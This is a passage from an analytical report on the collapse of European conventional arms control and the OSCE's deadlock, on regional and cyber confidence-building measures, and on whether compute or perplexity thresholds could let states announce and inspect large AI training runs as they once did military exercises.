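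In November of that year the parties, by then thirty, signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul. It replaced the limits on the two alliances with two ceilings for each country, one on its own forces and one on all forces on its soil, including foreign ones. Foreign troops could stay only if the host country consented. Russia still had troops in Moldova and Georgia, whose governments wanted them to leave. At the Istanbul summit Russia promised to withdraw from Moldova by the end of 2002, to close two of its four bases in Georgia by July 2001, and to negotiate about the other two.

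Russia removed some weapons from Moldova, but the withdrawals stopped soon after the Moldovan president rejected a Russian peace plan in November 2003 that would have kept Russian soldiers in the country for years. NATO's members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had kept its promises. Russia answered that the troops were a matter between it and the two host countries, and that nothing in the treaty made ratification depend on withdrawing them. Parliaments in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine approved the adapted treaty, but no NATO country ratified it, so it never came into force.

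NATO's members were defending the rule that foreign troops need the host country's consent, which would mean little if states ratified it while one of them was ignoring it. But they let a dispute over fewer than 2,000 soldiers in Moldova hold up new limits for the whole continent. The old treaty also had no procedure for new states to join, so Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania entered NATO in 2004 with no treaty limits on forces there, while Russia still had to observe special limits on its forces near its northern and southern borders.

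President Vladimir Putin announced in April 2007 that Russia would stop applying the CFE Treaty, and the suspension took effect that December. Russia cited NATO members' failure to ratify the adapted version of the treaty, NATO's enlargement, and plans for American bases in Bulgaria and Romania. A month before the suspension, Russia had handed back Batumi, its last base in Georgia outside the breakaway regions. After the suspension, Russia refused CFE inspections and stopped supplying data on its forces. NATO members kept sending Russia their own data until November 2011.

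### War in Georgia and a short thaw

In July 2008 Russian forces held an exercise called Kavkaz-2008 just north of Georgia. Moscow said about 8,000 troops took part, below the 9,000 at which the Vienna Document required advance notice. The exercise ended on 2 August. Five days later Georgian forces shelled Tskhinvali, the main town of the breakaway region of South Ossetia, and the Russian army then drove deep into Georgia. In 2009 an EU inquiry led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini found that the Georgian attack had started the open war, but that Russia's response went far beyond defence.

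Russia then recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, the other breakaway region, as independent states and stationed troops in both. This made the dispute over the adapted treaty almost impossible to settle, because Russia claimed that the two "states" had consented to its troops, while nearly every other government held that only Georgia could consent.

The two sides still tried to repair the damage. Dmitry Medvedev, who became Russian president in May 2008, proposed a new treaty on European security, and Western governments steered the idea into talks at the OSCE. In 2010 and 2011, 36 countries discussed reviving limits on conventional weapons. Those talks failed, largely because the countries could not agree on how to require a host state's consent to foreign forces on its territory. The OSCE states revised the Vienna Document in 2011, but most of the changes were technical.

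### Exercises just under the threshold

After 2008 Russia increasingly arranged its exercises so that the Vienna Document's stricter rules did not apply. In 2009 it held a large exercise with Belarus, called Zapad, and another in north-western Russia, called Ladoga, at about the same time. NATO officials thought the two belonged together, but Russia treated them as separate and so did not count their troops together.

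The official troop numbers were also repeatedly just below the 13,000 that would have required observers, as at Zapad in 2017. For the 2021 exercise, Belarus announced 12,800 troops on its territory, while the Russian defence ministry advertised about 200,000 participants in total. Both figures could be correct under the rules, because the larger one included troops at many training grounds and under many commanders.

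Russia also revived the unannounced "snap" exercise in 2013. On 26 February 2014 Putin ordered one for about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next morning armed men without insignia seized Crimea's parliament. Snap exercises need no advance notice. They have a military purpose, but this one also drew attention to Ukraine's eastern border while Russian forces were taking Crimea.

NATO also held large exercises, and Russia complained about how many took place near its borders, but the alliance usually announced them. Trident Juncture, held in and around Norway in 2018, involved about 50,000 personnel, and Russian officers observed it.

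In 2011 the participating States agreed to reissue the Vienna Document at least every five years, but they could not agree on a new version in 2016 or later. Western governments proposed lower thresholds, more inspections and fewer exemptions. Russia replied that it would not discuss greater openness while NATO pursued a policy of containing it. Russia also had reason to refuse because the proposals would have closed the gaps it was using.

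Even evasion gave other governments some information. Zagorski (2024), in *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE after the War*, argues that a state that starts exploiting loopholes or sharing less information gives its neighbours an early warning of trouble. Zagorski, who heads disarmament research at an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, thinks they received such a warning before the invasion of 2022. It would have been clearer if Russia had not been skirting the same rules for more than a decade, including years when it did not invade.

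### The end of Open Skies and the CFE Treaty

The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia for years of building a missile that the treaty banned. NATO's other members supported the accusation, which Russia denied.

America's European allies were much less happy when the United States announced in May 2020 that it would also leave the Open Skies Treaty. It complained that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and kept observation aircraft away from the borders of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Russia had also refused a flight over a large military exercise in 2019. European governments agreed that these were violations but wanted to keep the treaty. The United States has excellent satellites and could do without the flights, but many of its allies had no comparable source of images.

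The American exit took effect in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass photographs of Russian territory to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. By then its troops were gathering near Ukraine for the second time that year.

Russia completed its withdrawal from the CFE Treaty on 7 November 2023, almost sixteen years after it stopped applying the treaty. NATO's members suspended the treaty the same day. According to press reports that Zagorski cites, they had practical as well as political motives. Suspension gave the United States more freedom to station forces in northern Europe and ended the duty to send data on those forces to Belarus, which was still a party and could have passed the data to Moscow. Belarus suspended the treaty in May 2024.

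No government has formally suspended the Vienna Document, but little of it still works between Russia and the West. Graef notes that Russia and Ukraine have stopped taking part in the annual exchange of military data. The Western policy of "no business as usual" also rules out inspections in Russia and Belarus, so even if Russia readmitted inspectors, NATO members would have to change that policy before sending any.

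### How the veto reached the organisation itself

In the 1970s, governments could veto little in the CSCE besides its texts. The OSCE also has missions, a budget, senior officials and a one-year chair, all of which must be approved by consensus. These additions made the organisation more useful in the 1990s, but they also gave each government more ways to obstruct it.

Mission mandates are especially easy to block because they expire, so a state can close a mission just by refusing an extension. Russia ended the mission in Georgia this way in 2009, after demanding that the OSCE treat South Ossetia as separate from the rest of the country. Belarus closed the OSCE office in Minsk at the end of 2010, after criticism of its presidential election. In 2017 Azerbaijan ended the office in neighbouring Armenia, which the Armenian government wanted to keep. Russia ended the monitoring mission in Ukraine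 the same way in 2022.

Deadlock over money has had a milder result. *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE’s mounting challenges and struggle for relevance* (Stephanie Liechtenstein, 2025) reported that the OSCE had gone without an approved budget since 2021. It ran on monthly instalments based on that year's total of just over €138 million. Staff could carry on working, but inflation reduced what the money could buy and nobody could plan far ahead. At the ministers' meeting in Vienna in December 2025, the United States demanded a cut of at least €15 million a year, or about 11 per cent, and threatened to leave the organisation. It also declined, for the first time since 2022, to join the other Western states in condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

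Governments now routinely disagree over who should lead the OSCE. In July 2020 its four most senior officials all lost their posts because governments would not renew one or another of them. Russia later refused to let Estonia, a NATO member, chair the organisation in 2024, and Malta agreed to step in about a month before the term began. The states chose Switzerland to chair in 2026 only in the final days of 2024, after that year's meeting of ministers had ended. The next chair normally joins the current and previous ones in a group called the Troika. By the end of 2025 the states had not chosen a chair for 2027, so Switzerland began its term with one Troika seat vacant.

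Western governments have found ways around some vetoes. After Russia closed the OSCE's project office in Ukraine in 2022, the Secretariat started a new programme there, funded by voluntary contributions instead of the common budget. When the states could not agree to hold their annual human rights meeting, Poland, which held the chair that year, organised a conference in Warsaw on its own authority, an option that exists only when the OSCE has a chair.

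### The dispute over the chair in Lugano

The OSCE's states adopted a budget for 2026, their first in five years, and in late November of that year they agreed on one for 2027. According to the Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel, quoted in Corriere del Ticino's *L'OSCE saluta Lugano senza presidenza, «in gioco c'è tutto»* (2026), they had not approved a budget so early in twenty years. But when ministers met in Lugano on 3 December, the organisation had nobody to lead it in 2027.

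Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway were willing to chair the OSCE. Several faced opposition, for largely unrelated reasons. Türkiye has blocked Cyprus, whose government it does not recognise. Kosovo Online's *OSCE 50 years after the Helsinki Act remains blocked due to violations* cited this as evidence that the war in Ukraine is not the only dispute paralysing the organisation. European Union governments support Cyprus but oppose Georgia, which they accuse of becoming less democratic. The publication Rapporteur, quoted in *Armenia, Azerbaijan and four other countries seek OSCE chairmanship* (2026), pointed out that the same complaint could apply to Azerbaijan, an important supplier of gas to Europe. Russia had not said whether it would accept Norway, a NATO member.

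After an emergency meeting in mid-November, Switzerland tried to break the deadlock by proposing that the states choose the chairs for 2027, 2028 and 2029 together. A government that disliked one country could then accept it in return for another it preferred, much as the baskets had let delegations trade concessions on different subjects in the 1970s. Reports differ on which countries the package contained. EUalive's *Switzerland to propose Austria-Norway-Kazakhstan trio to break OSCE chairmanship deadlock* (2026) listed Austria, Norway and Kazakhstan before the proposal came out. Rapporteur later described a package of Armenia, Azerbaijan and either Austria or Norway.

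Swiss foreign minister Ignazio Cassis told the meeting that most states supported the approach, but that "a majority is not yet a consensus". He said that evening that the OSCE was in a critical condition but not paralysed, and that states could let it die by failing to name a chair (Südostschweiz's *OSZE-Nachfolge laut Ignazio Cassis noch immer nicht geklärt*).

The ministers reached agreements in Lugano on managing risks during conflicts, anticipating how new technologies affect security, and preventing torture, according to Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026). But they left without a chair for 2027. Closing the meeting on 4 December, Fasel warned that without one there would be "no more Permanent Council, no more decisions and no more dialogue". Consultations were to continue in Vienna the following week, according to a swissinfo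 report relayed in Ziegler's *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country* (2026).

Norway looked like the most likely candidate to chair the OSCE. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said on 4 December that the country could serve in 2027 or 2028 if this was part of a wider agreement (Teige, 2026, *Norway Is in the Running to Lead the OSCE*). Austria offered to serve in 2028. If the states do not agree on a chair by 31 December, the OSCE will start a year without one for the first time. The Secretariat would still have its budget, but nobody could convene the Permanent Council or appoint special envoys, and the chair's informal conferences would stop.

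### Do the dates fit the Russian or the Western account?

Most Western governments blame Russian revisionism, meaning Moscow's readiness to overturn the settlement of the 1990s by force. This fits the wars of 2008, 2014 and 2022, each of which wrecked part of the system. It also fits Russia's decision to keep troops in Moldova against that country's wishes, long before Putin suspended the CFE Treaty. It fits the years around 2000 less well. Russia signed the adapted CFE Treaty and ratified it in 2004, which a government bent on escaping all limits would have had little reason to do. Russian revisionism also cannot explain Türkiye's objection to Cyprus or the American threat to leave the OSCE.

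Russian officials hold the West responsible. At the Vienna meeting in 2025, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko blamed the end of arms control on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, its enlargement and what he called "Western aggressive policies". In Lugano a year later, he said several Western countries had never taken the Helsinki commitments seriously.

The order of events also weakens this account. NATO admitted three former Warsaw Pact members and bombed Yugoslavia in the spring of 1999, yet Russia signed the adapted treaty that November and ratified it a few months after seven more countries had joined the alliance. NATO's forces in Europe were also shrinking for most of this period. The US Army shipped its last tanks home from Germany in 2013, a year before Russia seized Crimea. The invasions broke several Helsinki principles, but enlargement broke none, because the Final Act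 gives every state the right to join an alliance.

Russia's complaint is strongest for the years 2004 to 2008. Moscow had ratified a treaty that would have let NATO's new Baltic members accept limits, but the alliance would not bring it into force. In early 2007 the United States also began talks on placing missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. In April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members, without saying when. A more flexible Western policy might have kept the CFE Treaty alive in 2007. The case that it would have prevented the 2022 invasion is much weaker, because by then Russia's demands went far beyond arms control and included Ukraine's political future.

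The two sides probably share responsibility for failing to renew the limits before 2008. After that, Russia's use of force was the main cause of the stall, because it left the other governments with little reason to believe Russia's promises.

### A fair-weather design and new weapons

Another possible explanation is that the agreements work only while the main powers want stability anyway, so they were bound to fail when relations worsened. Zagorski writes that conventional arms control has historically been "most difficult when it was most needed", and gives the fruitless MBFR talks as an example. He also doubts that openness always builds confidence. In a tense period, a government may read its rival's notice of an exercise as a deception, and inspectors' findings may start new arguments.

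The 2011 revision of the Vienna Document supports this explanation, since it came during the brief thaw and no later attempt to revise it succeeded. But the agreements were more durable than the explanation implies. Russia kept accepting Vienna Document inspections for almost eight years after it seized Crimea, and stopped only a few weeks before the full-scale invasion. Openness evidently suited both sides during a long period of hostility, as it had in 1986. The explanation also does not account for why Russia stopped wanting stability on the existing terms, which is the more important question.

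Technology is the least convincing explanation for the collapse. The CFE Treaty limited five kinds of weapon and did not cover most drones, cruise and ballistic missiles, air defences or warships. These gaps matter a lot now, but in 2007 governments were arguing about tanks, bases and soldiers. Russia also used large columns of the kinds of vehicle the treaty had limited when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

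New weapons are a bigger obstacle to restarting arms control. Graef and Zagorski both point to drones and long-range precision weapons, which can strike far behind a front without troops massing first. A future agreement would have to cover launchers hundreds of kilometres from the border and units that can move there quickly, and inspectors would find both much harder to check than tanks in a depot. Zagorski also expects Russia and NATO to finish their current military build-ups before they consider any limits, and NATO usually needs five or six years to carry out a new force plan.

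## What happened when the model was copied in other regions and in cyberspace?

No other region has reproduced the whole European system. The closest copy covers China's borders with Russia and three Central Asian states, where two agreements from the 1990s limit military forces and a joint body still supervises them. Middle Eastern governments drew up similar measures, but their talks collapsed in 1995 over Israel's nuclear status. Two Asian forums brought rivals together but achieved little beyond voluntary steps. The OSCE's measures for cyberspace don't include counting or inspection, and Russia still takes part in them.

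### The Middle East, 1992–95

After the Madrid peace conference of 1991, Israel negotiated directly with its neighbours while five working groups discussed regional problems. *Parties of the Madrid Peace Conference create the Arms Control and Regional*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the groups' subjects as arms control and regional security (ACRS), economic development, water, refugees and the environment. Thirteen Arab states, Israel, a Palestinian delegation and several outside powers took part in ACRS, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023). Syria and Lebanon stayed away, and the sponsors did not invite Iran, Iraq or Libya.

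ACRS held six plenary sessions between 1992 and 1994. It had two baskets, an operational one for practical measures and a conceptual one for long-term aims. A study from the Israeli research institute INSS lists the measures officials worked on: advance notice of exercises, an exchange of military information, a regional communications network, three regional security centres, and a joint exercise in sea rescue and avoiding naval incidents. Governments never put most of these measures into practice.

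Egypt and Israel disagreed about what the talks should address first. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but has never confirmed it, and has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Egypt wanted to discuss a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, while Israel wanted to start with modest measures and leave nuclear weapons until it had made peace with the whole region, including states that were not at the talks. The dispute worsened in 1995, when the NPT's members met to decide whether to extend the treaty. Egypt then refused to continue until ACRS took up the zone, and the talks stopped.

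Egypt probably had other reasons besides the nuclear dispute. Jentleson, a political scientist who served in the American delegation in 1993–94, wrote that Israel's progress with Jordan and with Turkey provoked counter-reactions from Egypt, Syria and others. The wider peace process was also in trouble by 1995.

Still, the dispute suggests that the CSCE benefited because Washington and Moscow acknowledged their nuclear weapons and negotiated about them elsewhere. The 35 states could therefore discuss troops and tanks without settling the nuclear question first. Egypt had no separate negotiation with Israel in which to raise that question. Israel and Arab states did not hold face-to-face talks on regional arms control again until 2013–14, when five rounds of consultations in Switzerland also failed.

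### The ASEAN Regional Forum and CICA

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) started its Regional Forum (ARF) in 1994. The forum has 27 participants, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and both Koreas. A 1995 plan set out three stages: confidence-building, preventive diplomacy and eventually ways of dealing with conflicts. The participants exchange assessments of regional security, hold seminars and rehearse disaster relief. They have no duty to announce exercises or admit inspectors, and most of their work is still in the first stage.

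The forum decides by consensus and moves only as fast as its most reluctant government will accept. China in particular has been wary of preventive diplomacy that might draw outsiders into its disputes over the South China Sea. Several members of ASEAN, which chairs the forum, are parties to those disputes, so ASEAN is less detached than Austria or Switzerland was in the 1970s.

Kosaka (2026) cites the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process* as a reminder that a gradual process does not always succeed. Kosaka still recommends confidence-building measures for Asia, arguing that negotiating them can be useful even before anyone agrees, and that middle-sized states could keep the talks going. Kosaka sees diplomatic recognition as the main obstacle. Western refusal to recognise East Germany held up multilateral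 talks in Europe in the 1960s, and Taiwan and North Korea now pose a somewhat similar problem. North Korea joined the ARF in 2000, but Taiwan has no seat, even though the Taiwan Strait is one of the most likely places for a war in the region.

Kazakhstan proposed the Conference on Interaction and Confidence-Building Measures in Asia (CICA) in 1992, and its first summit took place in Almaty ten years later. By 2022 it had 28 members, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and Israel. In 2004 its members adopted a catalogue of measures on economic, environmental, human and military matters and on newer threats such as terrorism. Each government chooses which measures to carry out, and members began with the less sensitive subjects. A state can therefore be an active member without telling its neighbour anything about its troops on their shared border. Two pairs of members fought each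 other in 2025: India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran.

Both forums cover many subjects, as the CSCE did, but neither has made agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. A government that dislikes military openness can therefore refuse it without losing anything it wants on other subjects.

### The border agreements of Shanghai and Moscow

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. In April 1990 the two governments agreed on principles for reducing forces there. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan continued the negotiations as a single "Joint Party" facing China. The five presidents signed an agreement on military confidence-building in Shanghai on 26 April 1996. Its text is in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (1996). The main rules apply within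 100 km of the border on each side:

- Limits: no exercise may involve more than 40,000 troops along the eastern part of the Russian–Chinese border. Along the western part and the Central Asian borders, the limit is 4,000 troops or 50 tanks.
- Notice: a state must give ten days' notice of an exercise with more than 25,000 troops. It must also announce troops entering the zone temporarily if they number 9,000 or bring 250 tanks.
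- Observers: the host must invite them to exercises of 35,000 troops or more, and on a reciprocal basis from 25,000.
- Data: each December the two sides exchange figures on troops and main weapons in the zone, which neither may pass to anyone else without the other's consent.
- Questions: a state asked about an unclear situation has seven days to reply, or two in an emergency.

The agreement also uses the Vienna Document's troop and tank thresholds for exercises, but makes notice and invitations at those levels voluntary. Along the Central Asian borders, an exercise within the 4,000-troop limit is always too small to require notice or observers. A government with doubts can ask for an explanation, but the other side decides whether to invite it to look. So the 1996 agreement is stricter than the Stockholm Document on the size of exercises but much weaker on checking them.

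The same five states signed a second agreement in Moscow on 24 April 1997, which limited the forces in the border zone and provided for inspections. A joint group still supervises both agreements. In April 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi wrote to the group and called the agreements a successful example of building political trust, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary* (2026). The letter gives no figures on inspections or compliance, and because the data are secret, outsiders have little evidence for checking his claim.

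The agreements have probably lasted because both sides wanted the same thing. Russia could not afford its old garrisons in the Far East, China had more pressing military concerns elsewhere, and the two were already settling their border. The Los Angeles Times' *Cooperation Pact Signed by Russia, China* reported that at the signing in 1996, the five leaders offered their accord as a model for other Asian and Pacific powers. China and India signed a similar agreement that November, but without settling their border. The limits and notices they agreed to evidently did not make up for the border dispute, because in June 2020 their soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley and at least 24 died.

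### The OSCE's sixteen measures for cyberspace

In cyberspace the OSCE states tried to adapt their own model. They set up an informal working group in 2012 and adopted eleven measures on 3 December 2013. They added five on 10 March 2016, as recorded in the OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016). The full list, with the official numbers in brackets, falls into four types:

- Sharing views and policies: national views on threats (1), steps to keep the internet open and secure (4), national strategies and organisation (7), and definitions of technical terms (9).
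- Communicating about incidents: consultations to prevent misunderstandings (3), national contact points (8), use of the OSCE's communications network (10), and work on protected channels (13).
- Meeting: use of the OSCE as a platform for dialogue (5), meetings of national experts at least three times a year (11), and workshops and seminars (12).
- Practical co-operation: links between the responsible national bodies (2), laws that make it easier to work together against criminals and terrorists (6), partnerships with companies (14), protection of critical infrastructure (15), and responsible reporting of software flaws (16).

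Nearly all of these are voluntary. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2016) welcomed their voluntary nature and the key role the text gives to states, saying both reflected Russia's own approach.

Under measure 8, each government names people whom other governments can reach when they suspect a serious incident. The OSCE's Secretariat runs communication checks, contacting the listed people to see whether they respond. Governments can learn from these checks whether a channel works before they need it, but not whether another government will answer honestly in a crisis.

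Participants also meet once a year, and attendance has fallen. The OSCE reported 86 contact points from 51 states in June 2024 and 69 people from 41 states in 2025. Its Transnational Threats Department counted 63 people from 41 states in June 2026.

### Why software cannot be counted as tanks can

In SWP's *Keeping the Lights On* (2026), a podcast from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, Alexandra Paulus compares tanks with exploits, which are ways of using software flaws to break into systems. A tank is just as dangerous after its owner has declared it, but an exploit loses value once others know about it. They can repair the flaw, so a government that listed its exploits would be giving them up.

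Counting cyberweapons would not work well even if governments were willing. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) explains that malicious software can be copied and sent around the world in seconds, and that states have no agreed definition of a cyberweapon. Attackers, spies and defenders testing their own networks all use the same tools. Some intruders use hardly any special software and rely on the administrative programs already on the system, so an inspector might find nothing to count. Inspectors would also need access to sensitive networks and could learn how to attack them.

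Military budgets have long helped governments judge one another's priorities, but computer spending is hard to divide into attack and defence. Pleil thinks information on recruitment, cyber units and contracts with companies that sell offensive tools might still reveal trends. Nuclear facilities are also sensitive, yet states admit international inspectors to them. But no cyber measure has yet included its own means of verification, which Pleil attributes to a lack of both practical methods and political will.

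The OSCE measures avoid the problem by calling for information a government can share without weakening its military position, such as a telephone number or a published strategy. This also made them easy for other organisations to copy. The Organization of American States, the ARF, CICA, the United Nations and the Economic Community of West African States have all adopted cyber measures. Pleil finds that agreeing on the text of the measures has been easier than carrying them out, and that the ARF has relied mainly on workshops.

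The drawback is that the measures reveal little about intentions, since a state planning a cyberattack can name a contact point as easily as any other state.

### The cyber measures during the war in Ukraine

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many OSCE states stopped sending Russia and Belarus military information over the organisation's network, according to SWP (2025). The cyber working group continued with Russia as a participant. Nadja Douglas, who leads SWP's research on the OSCE, said in July 2026 that the group was one of the last places in the organisation where exchange with Russia was possible, and that most states were still carrying out the measures. The group treats its work as technical and does not address who was behind an attack. On 23 November 2026, it heard a briefing on AI and cybersecurity by James Shires of the research organisation Virtual Routes (2026).

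Douglas roughly estimates that cyber incidents in the OSCE region have risen several-fold since 2022. Paulus said that in December 2025 Russian attackers came close to shutting down part of Poland's energy supply. She has found no evidence that confidence-building measures played a role in governments' public accusations, strategies or diplomatic statements about cyberattacks. She acknowledges that this does not prove the measures failed, since military planners are unlikely to reveal what they would have done without a telephone call.

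Paulus also questions how often the problem arises. Research suggests that cyber operations often replace more violent action, as when the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet program against an Iranian nuclear plant instead of bombing it. Douglas replies that constant smaller attacks can still be destabilising over time. She adds that the measures were never meant to stop deliberate attacks, and that smaller states such as Moldova and Armenia have benefited from training and exchanges through the OSCE.

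Switzerland devoted its last thematic conference as OSCE chair to cyberspace. Its defence minister, Martin Pfister, opened the conference in Zug on 29 September 2026. He said that governments must set up channels before they need them, and that mediation has to follow if confidence-building fails (La Télé's *La Suisse promeut la cyberdiplomatie à Zoug sous l’égide de l’OSCE* (2026)). The conference plan included an exercise in which delegates would test preventive diplomacy during massive cyber incidents, according to Vindobona's *Swiss Diplomacy Faces Tough Test This Year* (2026). New measures would still need consensus, which Douglas considered out of reach. She thought the existing measures could not be adopted today.

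### Which features mattered?

The border agreements suggest that neutral brokers and negotiations linking several subjects are not always necessary. Helsinki needed them because East and West wanted different things, whereas China and Russia both wanted fewer troops on their border. It was not enough to bring rivals together in the ARF and CICA, or to have objects to count in the Middle East, where Israel would not discuss the weapon that mattered most to Egypt. Inspection succeeded only where governments already wanted calmer relations. The five cases differ in too many ways to show which feature was decisive.

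| Case | Rivals inside | Linked subjects | Outside brokers | Countable objects | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSCE, to 1986 | Yes | Yes, in one package | Neutral states | Troops and tanks | On demand, within a quota |
| ACRS | Some; not Syria, Iran or Iraq | Parallel groups, no package | United States and Russia | Conventional forces; nuclear arms undeclared | None |
| ARF | Most; not Taiwan | No | ASEAN, partly an interested party | Little use made of them | None |
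| CICA | Yes | Many subjects, no package | Kazakhstan as convener | Little use made of them | None on demand |
| Shanghai and Moscow agreements | Yes | No | None | Troops and heavy weapons | Under the 1997 agreement |
| OSCE cyber measures | Yes | No | None | No | None |

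## Could large AI training runs be announced and inspected as military exercises were?

Governments could already announce large training runs, because a developer knows months ahead which chips it will use, where and when. Inspectors could visit the data centres and count the chips, but they could not yet prove what the chips were computing. Training compute, the obvious replacement for troop numbers as the threshold for announcement, is also becoming a poor guide to how capable a model will be.

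### The Stockholm rules applied to AI

A government can often see that a rival is building a huge data centre, but not whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model. The tanks near the border posed a similar problem, and most of the Stockholm rules have a fairly natural counterpart in AI training.

| Stockholm Document (1986) | Counterpart for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
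| Notice from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Notice above an agreed amount of compute or number of chips | Better methods keep reducing the compute a developer needs |
| 42 days' notice | Notice before training starts | A run may last days or many months |
| Annual calendar | List of the runs planned for next year | Research plans change faster than army training schedules |
| Largest exercises only if forecast long before | Largest runs only if forecast long before | Models may improve greatly in the meantime |
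| Late notice for alerts | Late notice for unplanned runs | Developers can extend or restart a run, so many could claim the exception |
| Observers by invitation | Outside evaluators at the developer | Some already work inside two American companies |
| Inspection within 36 hours | Visits to data centres on demand | Inspectors can see chips but not computations |
| At most three inspections a year in each state | A similar quota | A few countries have most of the large sites |

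If every state had to accept the same number of visits, most of the important data centres would go unvisited. The Vienna Document requires a state to accept one evaluation visit for every 60 military units it reports. A similar rule would suit AI better, since states with more chips would have to accept more visits.

### The thresholds in present laws

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that the model will pass it. This notification is probably the closest equivalent in force to a Stockholm notice, but it goes to the Commission rather than to rival states, and it may arrive after training has begun.

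California's 2025 law SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including the compute a developer spends on later rounds of training. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Both laws deal mainly with safety plans and incident reporting, and neither requires companies to announce a training run in advance. But under a US executive order of October 2023, companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the federal government, describe how they would protect the model from theft, and report safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

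The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the Californian figure, and make states declare and monitor runs from 10²² FLOP. Because it bans large runs, the draft resembles the CFE Treaty more than the Stockholm Document.

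### Why compute says less than it did

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, although it thinks the change would affect it more than most of its competitors.

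Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, went further, suggesting that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, according to another Chinese outlet, 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Compute would still matter, because companies also need it for experiments and for generating training data. But a rule that counts only the operations in one run would miss much of that compute.

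The way developers train models has changed too. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and began in 2024 to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason step by step.

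Such models also improve when they work longer on an answer. On one well-known mathematics test, a hundredfold increase in the compute used for answering has typically raised scores from about 20 to 80 per cent. A notice of a training run would not cover this later use of compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the shift challenges laws that use the scale of pretraining to identify advanced models.

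Anthropic's disclosure worried some supporters of international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough, and perhaps already are. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones, and guessed that training one of the strongest had taken about 3×10²⁶ FLOP. If so, reproducing it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with a threefold gain in efficiency.

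Nesov's figures are guesses, but the disagreement is largely about timing. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. The CSCE states also lowered their troop threshold, but this took them some fifteen years, and the OSCE has not managed to revise the Vienna Document since 2011. A compute threshold would soon be out of date if rival states could change it only by consensus.

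The Stockholm agreement required notice of exercises that passed a threshold for either troops or tanks, which suggests a partial answer. States could require notice when a developer passes a threshold for either the compute used in a single training run or the number of chips working on AI research. The chip threshold would also cover experiments and reinforcement learning, which a limit on a single run can miss.

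### Perplexity as a yardstick

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, perplexity, on 22 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that perplexity gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the actual next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 3. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

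Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that companies adopt common limits, which they would not pass until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the broader political case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

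Perplexity has advantages over compute. It reflects improvements in algorithms as well as larger runs, and it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may bring new risks.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's losses and arguing that they would make a poor limit, mainly because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The table gives figures for four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports them. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

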